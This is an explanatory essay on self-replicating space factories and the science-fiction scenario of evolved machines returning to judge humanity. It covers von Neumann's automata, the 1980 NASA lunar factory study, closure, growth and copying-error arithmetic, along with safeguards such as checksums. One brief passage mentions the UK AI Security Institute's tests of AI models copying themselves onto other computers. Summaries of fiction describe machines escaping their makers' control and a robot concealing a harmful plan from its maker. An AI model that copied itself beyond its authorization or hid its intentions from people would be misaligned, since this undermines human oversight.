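# Self-replicating machines in space and the scenario of their return to judge humanity

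## What the scenario says and where it came from

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a set of machines, that builds a working copy of itself from the materials and energy around it. Nobody has yet built one that can start from raw rock. Novelists took up the idea well before scientists and engineers, who have discussed it seriously since the middle of the twentieth century, often as a cheap way to do heavy work in space. The scenario of the machines' return combines this engineering proposal with an idea from evolutionary biology. Machines that copy themselves for long enough, with nobody in charge, might evolve into something their makers never designed, and might then come back.

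In the scenario, a space agency or a company lands a factory on the Moon or an asteroid. The factory digs up rock, extracts metal and silicon, makes parts and assembles a second factory, which does the same. For some decades, operators on Earth direct the work and collect what it produces. Then they lose contact, perhaps because of a war or because nobody will pay for the receiving station. The factories keep copying themselves. Each copy differs slightly from the factory that made it, and after many thousands of rounds of copying, the newest machines have little in common with the original equipment. Some leave for other worlds. A few reach Earth, find the people whose ancestors sent the first factory, and pass judgment on them.

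According to *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), a history of the idea, the reason for sending such a factory is economic. The makers pay for one machine, and the population then doubles repeatedly at no further cost to them. Some proposals would have the machines mine asteroids and ship the products to Earth. Taylor and Dorin call a machine that people build to produce goods in this way a "maker-replicator", and one that can evolve an "evo-replicator". Engineers who work on maker-replicators usually regard evolution as a danger that the design should prevent. In the scenario, a maker-replicator becomes an evo-replicator after its makers have stopped watching.

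### The five steps

In the scenario, self-replicating machines are sent into space, copy themselves, change, return, and judge humanity. Each step depends on the one before it and has a further requirement of its own.

1. People send a seed factory, the first load of equipment from which a larger self-replicating factory grows. They need a world within reach and a reason to pay for the trip.
2. The factory copies itself. For this the seed factory must arrive able to supply all the materials, parts and assembly steps from local sources. Engineers call the degree to which a system can do so its closure. If one kind of chip still has to come from Earth, copying stops soon after the deliveries do.
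3. The machines change. This takes many rounds of copying, errors that pass from a machine to its copies, and the absence of anyone who corrects them.
4. Some machines return. They must still work, be able to leave the world where they live, and have some cause to head for Earth in particular. Change does not supply that cause. Machines that have become very good at digging lunar soil may never leave it.
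5. The machines judge. They have to recognise human beings as their makers and measure human conduct against some standard. A swarm that came back for scrap metal would have returned without judging anyone.

The scenario requires five steps, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each step had a 50 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent, but nobody knows the real odds. The evidence is also weaker for the later steps. Copying is supported by a mathematical proof and several engineering studies, including one that NASA ran in 1980. Support for change comes from theory and computer models. Return and judgment rest on philosophical argument and fiction.

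### Generation, lineage and selection

The third step borrows three terms from biology. A generation is one round of copying. The copies that the seed factory builds form the first generation, and the machines that those copies build form the second. Generations matter more than years because inherited differences mostly enter when a machine makes a copy. A lineage is a machine together with all the copies descended from it. It can outlast every machine in it, and its branches can become so different that an observer would not guess they were related.

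Selection makes inherited traits more common in a population when they yield more surviving copies. It requires copies that differ from one another, differences that pass on to further copies, and some effect of those differences on how many copies survive. Poul Anderson's short story "Epilogue", which Freitas (1979) quotes at length in *Xenology*, illustrates this. In the story, people build robot rafts that mine the sea, copy themselves and come to shore for unloading. Each raft carries an electronic template with its full design. A global war then sterilises the Earth. Radiation damages the templates, and the rafts begin to build faulty copies. Most of these sink, but in a few the fault happens to stop them going to shore, where ordinary rafts wait for decades because no one is left to unload them. The faulty rafts spend that time mining and copying, so they leave more descendants, which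 inherit the fault. Much later, a raft appears that can take metal from other rafts, a richer source than seawater. Over hundreds of millions of years, a whole ecology develops.

No raft in this account plans anything or tries to improve, and even a small advantage is enough for a change to spread. Suppose that one raft in a thousand skips the shore, and that such rafts leave 10 percent more surviving copies than the rest. Their ratio to the ordinary rafts then grows by a tenth in each generation, and after 73 generations they are the majority. Changes spread because they leave more copies, whether or not the makers wanted them, and the first successful one here makes the rafts useless to people.

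Freitas distinguishes three kinds of machine evolution. In directed evolution, living beings design each new model and discard the poor ones, as people have done with cars and radios. In participative evolution, an intelligent machine does the designing. Natural evolution is selection alone, as with the rafts. Freitas guesses that directed evolution runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than natural evolution, and participative evolution one to ten million times faster. These numbers deserve little weight, because they rest on loose comparisons. One sets the 300 years of breeding that produced a miniature horse resembling an ancient ancestor against the 30 million years nature took to make the opposite change. Another sets the growth of computer memory against the growth of animal brains. The ranking is easier to accept than the figures. It matters for the scenario because a lineage that changes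 only by accident may need geological time, while machines that redesign their own offspring might need far less.

### Three scenarios that resemble it

The return scenario differs from the more familiar one in which machines take over on Earth. Taylor and Dorin, in *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of their history, consider the fear of a takeover perhaps the most prominent theme in early writing on evolving machines. In a takeover story, the makers share a planet with the machines throughout, so they can watch the change as it happens and fight it, adapt to it or profit from it for a while. In the return scenario, the machines change too far away for their makers to do any of this. The scenario also leaves open what the machines do on arrival, because they could judge humanity without conquering it.

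Another civilization might have built a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself in one star system and sends the copies on to others. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* summarises Laurence Manning's story *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933), in which alien robots live in caverns under the Earth, where a damaged ship stranded them tens of thousands of years ago. The robots find it funny that human beings think themselves masters of their machines. But human beings did not make these robots, so they cannot have wronged or neglected them in the way a maker might.

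Other probes only send data home. Such a probe may copy itself on the way, but the plan works only as long as the copies still match the original design and stay in contact with their operators. The return scenario assumes that both conditions have failed.

### From Butler to the pulp magazines

The idea of machines that copy themselves is older than the idea that they might evolve. In the 2024 *Afterword* to their history, Taylor and Dorin describe John Adolphus Etzler, a German inventor who in 1833 proposed a society without work, supplied by machines that would also make more machines. His financial plan assumed that the number of machines would grow tenfold every year. He did not consider that the machines might change as they multiplied, and he had little reason to before Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

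Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it appeared. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals. He traces their ancestry to the lever, and that of the pocket watch to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that people will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, probably well cared for. The tone is half joking, and the letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately.

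Butler's mechanism differs from the one in the return scenario. In his letter, people keep and improve the machines that are useful to them, and this selection plays the role that natural selection plays for animals and plants. The machines also depend on people for repair and reproduction, which gives them a reason to treat people kindly. On an asteroid out of contact with people, no one would select the machines, and the machines would not depend on anyone. Butler came closer to the engineering in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Taylor and Dorin explain that he argued there that machines reproduce as groups. No machine has to build a copy of itself if many different machines together build every member of the group. Designers of self-replicating factories mostly take the same approach.

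Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described how machines could evolve without a human choosing among them. In a talk to a Cambridge debating club in about 1867, he imagined a machine that learns from experience by tightening the bands between its wheels, and then supposed that it could make others like itself. Its descendants would vary slightly by accident. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest, so natural selection, which Marshall regarded as a purely mechanical process, would act on the machines. This account already contains the whole third step of the scenario. Hardly anyone knew of the paper because it did not enter the scientific literature until 1994, so it probably didn't influence the later stories.

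Early twentieth-century writers developed the other parts piece by piece. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", centers on who controls copying. The robots run most of the factory, but they cannot make the living material for new robots without a written formula that the last humans hold, so in modern terms their closure is incomplete. S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) removes this dependence on humans and adds machines that design their own offspring, anticipating Freitas's participative evolution by half a century.

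The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal moved the idea into space in his 1929 book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, which Taylor and Dorin discuss in their chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*. Bernal imagined hollow globes about ten miles across, each home to twenty or thirty thousand people, which grow by capturing meteoric matter and build new globes. As they multiply, they develop differently and compete for sunlight and asteroids, until the pressure drives some colony out of the solar system. This is a clear early picture of competition among self-copying structures in space, although the globes have crews. Bernal expected people to keep artificial life as a helper and to let it evolve freely only in experiments.

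Robert Moore Williams's *Robots Return* (1938), a pulp story from the same years, contains almost the whole scenario. Three robots travel to Earth from a distant planet to find out where their ancestors came from. They are surprised to learn that humans designed those ancestors and sent them into space as companions on a flight from a dying Earth. The humans died during the mission, while the robots settled on another world, reproduced and evolved. The makers are long dead by the time the robots arrive, so the robots could judge them only after their deaths.

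### Stories of machines that evolve unsupervised

Five later works treat machine evolution without human supervision at greater length, and they disagree about what drives it.

In Anderson's "Epilogue", the machines evolve through damage to their stored designs, followed by selection. The machines have stayed on Earth, though, and human astronauts return three billion years late to find them.

The machines in James P. Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983) also change because of damage. In the passage that Baen publishes, a factory run by robots builds up its workforce until a mixed party of machines moves a few miles off and builds a replica of the whole plant. The first factory then switches to producing goods for shipment. The alien makers intended this process, but an exploding star corrupts the programs of one ship, which lands on Saturn's moon Titan and starts the process from faulty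 instructions. The errors lead to a population of competing machine species. The novel appeared three years after the NASA study, and the blog post *Overlooked classic* guesses that Hogan knew of the study.

In Stanislaw Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), a human crew lands on a desert planet where the automata of a lost alien expedition have fought one another over energy and materials for millions of years. The survivors are tiny, simple machines that swarm when threatened, while larger and cleverer ones have died out. Lem thus gives a counterexample to the assumption, common from Butler onwards, that machines evolve towards greater intelligence. If he is right, a lineage could return to Earth with no members capable of judging humanity.

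In Rudy Rucker's novel *Software* (1982, reissued in *The Ware Tetralogy*, Rucker 2010), robots called boppers live on the Moon and are designed to keep changing. Each has ten months to build a copy of itself before its body falls apart, and they compete for the chips that a copy requires. Every ten months each must also connect to a machine called the One, which wipes many of its stored solutions so that it has to find new and better ones. The oldest bopper, Ralph Numbers, has been rebuilt thirty-six times over thirty years, compared with the three billion years in Anderson's version. The boppers return to their maker when a robot double visits the ageing Cobb Anderson, who designed the first of them, on a Florida beach. It promises him immortality out of gratitude but does not mention that the method involves taking his brain apart to record the pattern.

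Lem returned to the subject in the 1980s with *Peace on Earth*, in which the great powers have moved their arms race to the Moon. Each nation has a sealed sector, closed to people, where automated works design weapons, test them against one another and keep the better ones. The machines change first through this deliberate competition and then through fighting between the sectors. The narrator eventually carries a dust of microscopic machines back to Earth without knowing it, and the dust ruins the world's computers. It does not judge humanity, and most stories in which machines do judge people are about machines that never evolved in isolation.

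## How a machine could copy itself from local materials

The second step of the scenario needs a machine that can build another machine as complicated as itself. Plants and animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated. Manufacturing seems to work the other way, since a lathe is more complicated than the bolts it cuts and a car plant is more complicated than a car. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on this puzzle in the late 1940s, and his lectures on it were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He noticed that people find both patterns obvious, even though they conflict. The argument for the second is that a machine must contain a full description of what it builds as well as rules for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the one before.

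Von Neumann concluded that a machine needs some minimum number of parts to build its equal or better, and that machines with fewer parts can build only simpler ones. He guessed that the minimum is in the millions if the parts are simple and come in one or two dozen kinds. He admitted that he could not yet measure complication, so the threshold is a conjecture and has a weaker basis than his design for a machine that copies itself.

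### A description that the machine uses twice

Suppose that a machine carries plans of itself and builds from them. The plans are part of the machine, so complete plans would have to include a drawing of the plans, which would include a drawing of that drawing, and so on without end. Von Neumann escaped by leaving the plans out of the plans. His design has four components:

- The constructor, A, follows the description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X from the parts around it. It uses up the description as it works.
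- The copier, B, turns one description into two identical ones. It does not act on what they describe.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on at the right moments, joins the finished pieces and cuts them loose.
- The tape, φ(A + B + C), describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

Copying then takes three operations. C starts B, which turns the tape into two tapes. C next starts A, which uses up one of them while building a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally C attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and releases it. In symbols:

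(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The new machine now has everything the old one started with. A followed the tape as instructions, and B copied it as plain data. Ellery (2018), in *The Machine to End All Machines*, credits this double use with removing the infinite regress. B supplies the offspring's tape, so the tape never has to describe itself.

In this version the parent ends up without a tape and cannot reproduce again. An editorial note in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* gives the remedy, which is for B to make three copies instead of two, so that parent and offspring each keep one. The population then doubles in each round, rather than rising by one because only one machine at a time can reproduce.

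Von Neumann also addressed the suspicion that the argument is circular because C helps to build a machine that contains C. He first defined A, B and C so that they work for any machine X, and only then chose A + B + C as X.

Programmers use the same trick in a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Here is an English version: Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks." Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole text again. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, match the parts of a quine to A, B and C. They derive both the quine and von Neumann's machine from a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Under this theorem, for any computable rule that turns programs into other programs, some program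 behaves exactly as its transformed version does. If the rule turns each program into one that prints the original program's code, that program is a quine.

The tape can also describe an additional machine, D, which does something useful, such as smelting iron. The offspring then has its own D. According to Taylor and Dorin's chapter *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted machines that do useful work as well as reproduce, and this led him to a universal constructor, which can build any machine made of a given set of parts. Copying alone requires much less, because a factory on the Moon has to build only the machines on its own parts list. A commentator quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls universality "absurdly overkill" for that purpose.

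### The lake and the grid

In the kinematic model, one of two worlds von Neumann described for his machine, the machine floats among a limitless supply of loose parts that drift at random, as if on a lake. In 1948 he described eight kinds of part to a small group of friends. Four of them handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, an organ that welds parts together, another that cuts them apart, and a muscle that contracts on receiving a signal. The tape is a zigzag chain of girders, on which an extra girder sticking out from a joint stands for a one and a bare joint stands for a zero. When a part bumps into the machine, the machine tests it to identify it. A part that shortens when stimulated, for example, is a muscle. In the account by Freitas and Zachary (1981), the machine throws back any part that doesn't match the one specified on the tape and keeps trying others until it finds the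 right one.

This model leaves out energy, which von Neumann meant to add later, perhaps as a battery. It also assumes the parts already exist. He remarked that he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half. For a lunar factory it is, because the Moon has no ready-made motors or switches.

*Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) explains that the lake was unsatisfactory because exact rules for sensing, moving and welding would have been complicated and would have taught von Neumann little about chemistry or logic. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid of cells instead.

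The cellular model is an endless sheet of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and at each tick of a clock its next state depends only on its current state and those of its four neighbours. One state is blank. Sixteen states carry pulses up, down, left or right, four join and delay pulses, and eight occur briefly while a blank square is changing into another state. A machine is a pattern of states in a patch of squares. It builds without moving any parts, by sending trains of pulses down an arm that reaches into blank squares. The arm sweeps back over the area, leaving each square in the state that the machine's tape specifies, and a last pulse starts the new machine. If the tape describes the constructor itself, the new machine is a copy of the old one as it was at the start.

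The grid allowed rigorous proof, but even there the "universal" constructor cannot build everything. As Burks notes, its arm builds only machines that stay at rest until the starting pulse arrives, and no machine could produce certain patterns on the grid. Von Neumann left parts of the constructor unfinished. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits Thatcher with completing them, and Codd with a version that needs fewer states per cell but a more complex constructor.

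Freitas and Zachary list four properties that von Neumann demonstrated for the cellular model. It can compute whatever a general-purpose computer can, build things, build any machine that its parts allow, and build itself. The list leaves out evolution, although it was much of the point. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* stresses that he wanted to know the least that evolution requires, not the simplest way to copy something, which crystals already manage. His answer was a stored description that passes to the offspring with any accidental changes, so copying errors can be inherited. He argued that a machine can in principle have descendants more complicated than itself. He left open how often a random change would help and whether a long series of changes would lead anywhere.

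### Closure, or what the parts list must contain

Engineers have to deal with the half of the problem that von Neumann set aside, which is how to achieve closure. A factory has closure if its output at least matches everything it consists of and consumes. A 1980 NASA summer study gave closure its fullest early treatment, in a section of its report called *Feasibility*. The section distinguishes closure of matter, energy and information. A factory that makes all its own parts but relies on computers on Earth to control it has closure of matter but not of information.

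Each part needs a machine to make it, and that machine has parts too. *Feasibility* gives a simple test for whether the list of parts ever stops growing. Let r be the average number of new parts, not yet on the list, that are required to make each part. If r is more than 1, the list grows forever. If r is less than 1, the list eventually stops growing, and a first design with 1,000 kinds of part leads to a full list of 1,000 × (1 + r + r² + ...) = 1,000 / (1 − r) entries. An r of 0.8 gives 5,000 kinds of part, and an r of 0.95 gives 20,000. Designers of self-replicating factories therefore try hard to use the same few motors, gears and materials everywhere.

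The NASA engineer Georg von Tiesenhausen and a colleague argued that the list of machines needed to make all others must be finite. Existing machines contain a finite number of parts, making those parts takes fewer operations than there are parts, and those operations require fewer machines than there are operations. The world economy supports their conclusion, since it makes all its own machines. But their argument does not show that a complete set would fit on a rocket, and *Feasibility* acknowledges that nobody knows the smallest size at which a machine economy could support itself.

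### The NASA study of 1980

NASA became interested in self-replication because of the cost of working in space. In June 1979 its advisory council held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, where one group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, enough for power satellites with a capacity of 500 gigawatts. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the group estimated that with 100 tons of equipment on the lunar surface and an initial investment of about $1 billion, a factory that could not copy itself would take 6,000 years, while one that could would take less than 20. The slower factory's output works out at about 167 tons of cells a year, which is good for 100 tons of machinery but too little for a job this large.

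Robert Frosch, who ran NASA at the time, promoted the idea in a speech in San Francisco. He believed the technology already existed and that development would take about a decade. In the summer of 1980 NASA held a ten-week study of automation in space at the University of Santa Clara, for under $1 million. The leaders of the study had quietly decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems as too controversial. Frosch joined the discussions in the third week and insisted on including these systems, and four participants broke away to form a new team. Freitas, one of the four, edited the final report, so this part of the history comes from an interested party. Frosch left in 1981 with the change of administration, and his successors did not fund the plan.

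The team produced two designs. In one, each factory builds three complete replicas, then stops copying itself and makes goods, so three rounds yield 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. The other, better-known design starts with a 100-ton seed factory, which spreads outwards across the lunar surface and can also build new seeds for other sites.

After landing, the seed takes a year to unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc and haul the soil inside. There a chemical section separates the minerals and extracts the useful elements, partly with hydrofluoric acid. A fabrication section casts parts, finishes them with lasers and makes electronics. An assembly section turns the parts into machines, which the factory uses for repairs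 or growth, or sets aside for shipment. A roof of solar cells supplies the power. A central computer, partly buried to protect it from radiation, runs the factory. A network of radio stations lets the robots work out their positions when they are away from the factory.

The estimated masses of these components total 63 to 146 tons, and their estimated power demand is 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. The team chose 100 tons partly because it was roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions, and partly because Frosch and others had already used the figure. The copying time of one year was also a working assumption. *Feasibility* describes the numbers as crude estimates and the design as a proof of principle. It also allows for less independent versions, in which people operate the machines from Earth or live in the factory. NASA's catalogue summary of the chapter, *Replicating systems concepts*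 (1982), describes a "remotely controlled, reprogrammable" facility. If such a factory relied on operators on Earth to make its decisions, it would stop copying itself when they stopped sending instructions.

Development was to begin on Earth. Freitas and Merkle describe three stages:

1. A computer with robot arms assembles another computer and another set of arms from ready-made modules, such as circuit cards and arm joints.
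2. The arms build those modules from smaller pieces, including chips, motors, bearings and gears.
3. The arms build the machines that make the pieces, for instance a gear-making machine, until the system becomes a factory that people steer from a distance and later leave to run alone.

*Feasibility* divides the same programme into four phases and adds a "fertility test", in which the copy has to make a copy of its own to show that it has inherited the ability to reproduce. In the last phase the system gets only soil and ore, which the team expected to be the hardest part by far.

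### The last ten percent

The study's most useful calculation concerns how much soil a factory has to dig. For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of new machine is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the machine, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil in the lunar maria, the dark plains visible from Earth. With the study's value of 0.93 for E, a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a machine that is just 1 percent copper needs about 750 kilograms. If the plant extracts one element after another from the same soil, the scarcest ingredient sets the total.

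The team applied the formula to three lists of ingredients. With 84 elements, based on American industrial consumption, a factory needs 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of its own mass to reach full closure. With a shorter list of 28 elements, also based on American consumption, it needs 1,631 kilograms, and with the 18 elements of the lunar design it needs 45. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team assumed 93 percent recovery for every element, including those present only in traces. They also cover only raw elements, so they don't show whether a factory with enough silicon could make a chip.

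On all three lists, 90 percent closure takes 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, and the remaining 10 percent takes ten to a thousand times more digging. The team therefore advised that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and send the rest from Earth. Engineers call these imports "vitamins". They tend to be light but hard to make, like microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Partial closure makes sense for the makers, but it weakens the scenario because the factories could not keep copying themselves for long without supplies from Earth. At 95 percent closure, each new 100-ton factory needs 5 tons of vitamins, the parts that must be imported, so a thousand factories each making one copy need 5,000 tons. That tonnage doubles whenever the number of factories does, which would give the makers a growing reason to pursue full closure.

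### How fast the factories would multiply

The case for replication rests on a short formula. If M₀ is the starting mass and T the time that the factories take to double, then after a time t the mass is

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

Growing from 100 tons to a million tons is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes about 13.3 doublings (log₂ 10,000). If the doubling time T is one year, the growth takes a little over 13 years. If T is 18 months, it takes 20 years, which is about the limit of the Woods Hole estimate. If T is five years, it takes 66. The size of the seed matters much less, because landing 200 tons instead of 100 saves only one doubling.

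Breakdowns would slow growth only modestly unless they were frequent. If a tenth of all factories failed for good in each doubling period, the population would multiply by 1.8 instead of 2, and growth that would otherwise take 13.3 periods would take 15.7. If half failed, the population would not grow.

*Feasibility* projects an output of about a million tons a year after ten years in a "fast exponential" case, in which all existing factories cooperate on each new one, so that the population multiplies by about 2.7 a year. In the ordinary case, output passes a million tons a year only in the fifteenth year. These are working years, and the study's table allows two calendar years for each, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the lunar night. The two cases therefore take 20 and 30 calendar years.

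The growth also has to end by the time seeds cover the entire Moon, which would take about 3 billion of them, or between 31 and 32 doublings from one seed. Crowding could slow it much sooner, because a factory with neighbours on every side has no room for a copy next to it. Growth may then continue only at the edge of the field, unless the factories can move materials and machines through it.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, applies the same arithmetic to cost in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016). Ellery assumes that landing a kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million, so delivering a one-tonne seed costs $2 billion. Spread over a thousand copies, that is $2,000 per kilogram of factory, and over a million copies it is $2. These figures cover only transport and leave out the cost of developing a machine that can copy itself, which nobody can yet estimate.

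### What engineers have managed to build

Ellery's research tests how much of such a machine a 3D printer could make from lunar materials. One of his inspirations is RepRap, an open-source printer that prints its own plastic parts. RepRap does not print its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors, and a person has to assemble it. Ellery regards the electric motor as the key component. Lathes, drills, pumps, rovers and robot arms are mostly motors in different arrangements, so a printer that could make a complete motor could also make much of these machines.

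Even the motor has proved difficult. Ellery recounts that his first version used wires of a nickel-titanium alloy that contract when heated, but its printed plastic parts rubbed against each other too much. A metal version turned only about once a second because the wires had to cool between strokes. He then switched to a conventional motor with a core of thin steel layers separated by plastic. A laser printer made the steel layers, but the struts holding them together would let unwanted electric currents flow through the core. The design still required winding wire around each core and assembling the pieces. In 2018 Ellery reported significant progress on printed motors, but he still described them as work in progress.

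Chips are harder to make. According to Ellery, a modern chip foundry costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes. He considers a foundry totally infeasible in a self-replicating system and accepts that this also rules out present-day computers and high-efficiency solar cells. He proposes using vacuum tubes instead, the glass valves of early radios and computers, which need little more than nickel, tungsten and glass or ceramic. The printer would wire them into small networks of artificial neurons, a different one for each job. A controller his group built with two such neurons steered a desktop robot around obstacles.

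That controller falls far short of what a factory would need. NASA's seed needed about 272 billion bits of computer memory, while Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War, had 2,400 tubes. Von Neumann calculated that for a computer with 5,000 tubes to run for seven hours between errors, each tube could fail only about once in ten trillion operations, and he doubted that any tube was so reliable. The computers of his day stopped at an error until an engineer found the fault, but an abandoned lunar factory would have no engineer. Ellery replies that tubes withstand radiation better than chips. He cites a BBC transmitter tube that ran for 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years, but one tube's lifespan does not show how long thousands would work together.

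Tubes also need tungsten, which makes up less than half a part per million of the soil in the maria, so Ellery would drill for the remains of metallic asteroids in impact basins. He deliberately relies on imported salt for chlorine, as a means of control. He envisages a mobile factory of about 10 tonnes, a tenth the mass of the NASA seed. In his 2016 paper, he concludes that self-replicating machines are "within reach", but his prototypes support only the weaker claim that some of the necessary parts look printable.

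Other working devices start from ready-made components. Ellery describes robots that Gregory Chirikjian's group made from Lego kits. The simplest type consists of seven modules, and the robots assemble themselves on a flat surface with printed guide lines. This is roughly NASA's first stage. Industry has come close to this stage with highly automated factories. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make other robots, supervised by about 100 people. Such a plant cannot reproduce itself as long as its metal and chips come from outside suppliers.

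Between February and August 2026, Elon Musk described Optimus, the humanoid robot that his company Tesla is developing, as a von Neumann machine, and also spoke of self-replicating probes and factories on the Moon. These are aims, not existing devices. If one Optimus assembled another from parts that people delivered, it would pass NASA's first or second stage. To be a von Neumann machine on another world, a group of these robots would also have to use rock to make the motors and chips, as well as the equipment that produces them. To become a plan, Musk's aims would need a parts list, a closure calculation and a budget. The 1980 team started on the parts list and the closure calculation but never received a budget.

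### Copying software is a different problem

People also use the word "self-replication" for programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. These programs follow von Neumann's logic but face a far smaller practical problem, because blank memory is plentiful, uniform and ready for use, like the parts in his imagined lake. Zhang and colleagues point out that even copying a file depends on an operating system that the file does not contain. A program that spread to a thousand servers would not have built any of them, so in the NASA study's terms the entire computer is a "vitamin", a part that must be supplied from outside.

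The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how well they perform the tasks involved in copying themselves onto other computers. Those tests cover only software, and a model that passed them all would still need people to mine the metal and make the chips.

Each new factory needs a copy of the seed factory's stored description and control programs as well as its machines.

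## Whether the copies would change over generations

A new factory can differ from the one that built it for three reasons. Bits may flip while the old factory copies the stored description of its design. Parts may come out slightly wrong even though the description is correct. The machines may also deliberately redesign the factory. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent the others, so each needs its own.

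Most changes would not lead to evolution, because selection can act on a change only if the machine still works, its copies inherit the change, and the change makes them multiply faster or slower. A flipped bit in unused memory passes to every descendant but affects none of them. A cracked solar panel slows a factory down, but its copies get undamaged panels. An error that ruins the furnace stops the machine from making copies, so no descendant inherits it.

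Freitas and Merkle note that von Neumann's machine can survive some mutations. An error in the tape's description of the constructor, the copier or the controller will usually prevent the offspring from reproducing. But if the error is in the description of D, the additional machine that does useful work, the offspring has an altered D and still copies itself as well as before. In a lunar factory, the line that makes solar cells for Earth is a D. An error that shut this line down could spread like the fault that kept Anderson's rafts from the shore, because the factory would have more material left for copying.

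### Errors in the stored description

Suppose the description has L bits and each bit has a chance u of being copied wrongly. The chance that every bit is copied correctly is (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL) when u is small, where uL is the average number of errors per copy. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* gives the same formula for the fidelity of a genome.

Take a description of 10 billion bits (L = 10¹⁰) and one error per trillion bits copied (u = 10⁻¹²). Then uL is 0.01, and a copy is faithful with a probability of about 99 percent. The chance that 100 successive copies are all faithful is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. Other error rates give very different results for a description of the same length:

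| Error rate per bit | Average errors per copy | Chance of a faithful copy | Chance of 100 faithful copies in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 99% | 37% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00001 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

According to Ellery and Eiben, spacecraft communications typically have an error rate of 10⁻⁶, space systems routinely achieve 10⁻⁹, and self-replicating machines should aim for 10⁻¹⁵. Human cells make about one error per 100 million letters of DNA. The share of error-free copies also depends on the length of the description being copied. If it filled the 272 billion bits of memory in NASA's seed factory, an error rate of 10⁻¹² would leave 76 percent of copies error-free, and the chance of ten error-free copies in a row would be about 7 percent.

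With a 1 percent failure rate, a population growing from one factory to a million would make almost a million copies, and about 10,000 of them would contain a new error.

A lineage with too many copying errors dies out before it can evolve. Suppose that every error is fatal and that each factory builds two copies before it wears out. The average number of working copies per factory is then 2 × e^(−uL), which falls below 1 once there are more than about 0.69 errors per copy. The population then shrinks each generation until it dies out. This is called an error catastrophe, in which errors build up faster than they are corrected or weeded out. At an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which gives ten errors per copy, the lineage would probably end in the first generation. If only one error in a hundred is fatal, however, the lineage can survive up to 69 errors per copy. Many copies would then survive with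 small differences, and selection could act on those differences.

### Rejecting faulty copies

The makers would probably protect the description. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions that stop a faulty copy from reproducing. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, revives the argument in a dispute over whether any civilization would risk building such probes. Wiley proposes that any mutant copy could be prevented from ever starting to work, and that "a simple checksum might suffice".

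A checksum is a short number calculated from a long file. The old factory calculates one for the new copy of the description and compares it with the correct value. If the two numbers differ, the factory discards the copy and makes another. Freitas and Merkle compare the checksum to an activation key. Without the right key, construction stops, or the new machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

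A 256-bit checksum has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. With a good checksum formula, a random error gives an effectively random value, so a corrupted copy has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing. Wiley assumes that filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies. If 1 percent of them had errors, a billion would be corrupted, and the expected number that passed the check would be about 10⁻⁶⁸. For random copying errors, this strongly supports Tipler and Wiley. The check also adds little work, since the factory would have to repeat only one copy in a hundred.

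At higher error rates, rejection alone is wasteful. With an average of ten errors per copy, a factory would need about 22,000 attempts to get one clean description. Correcting the errors would work better, and the simplest method is to store three versions of the description and take a majority vote on each bit. A bit is then wrong only if at least two of the three versions are wrong. If errors in the versions are independent, the probability of this is about 3u². At an error rate of 10⁻⁹, that is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per bit, or about one faulty description in 30 million copies.

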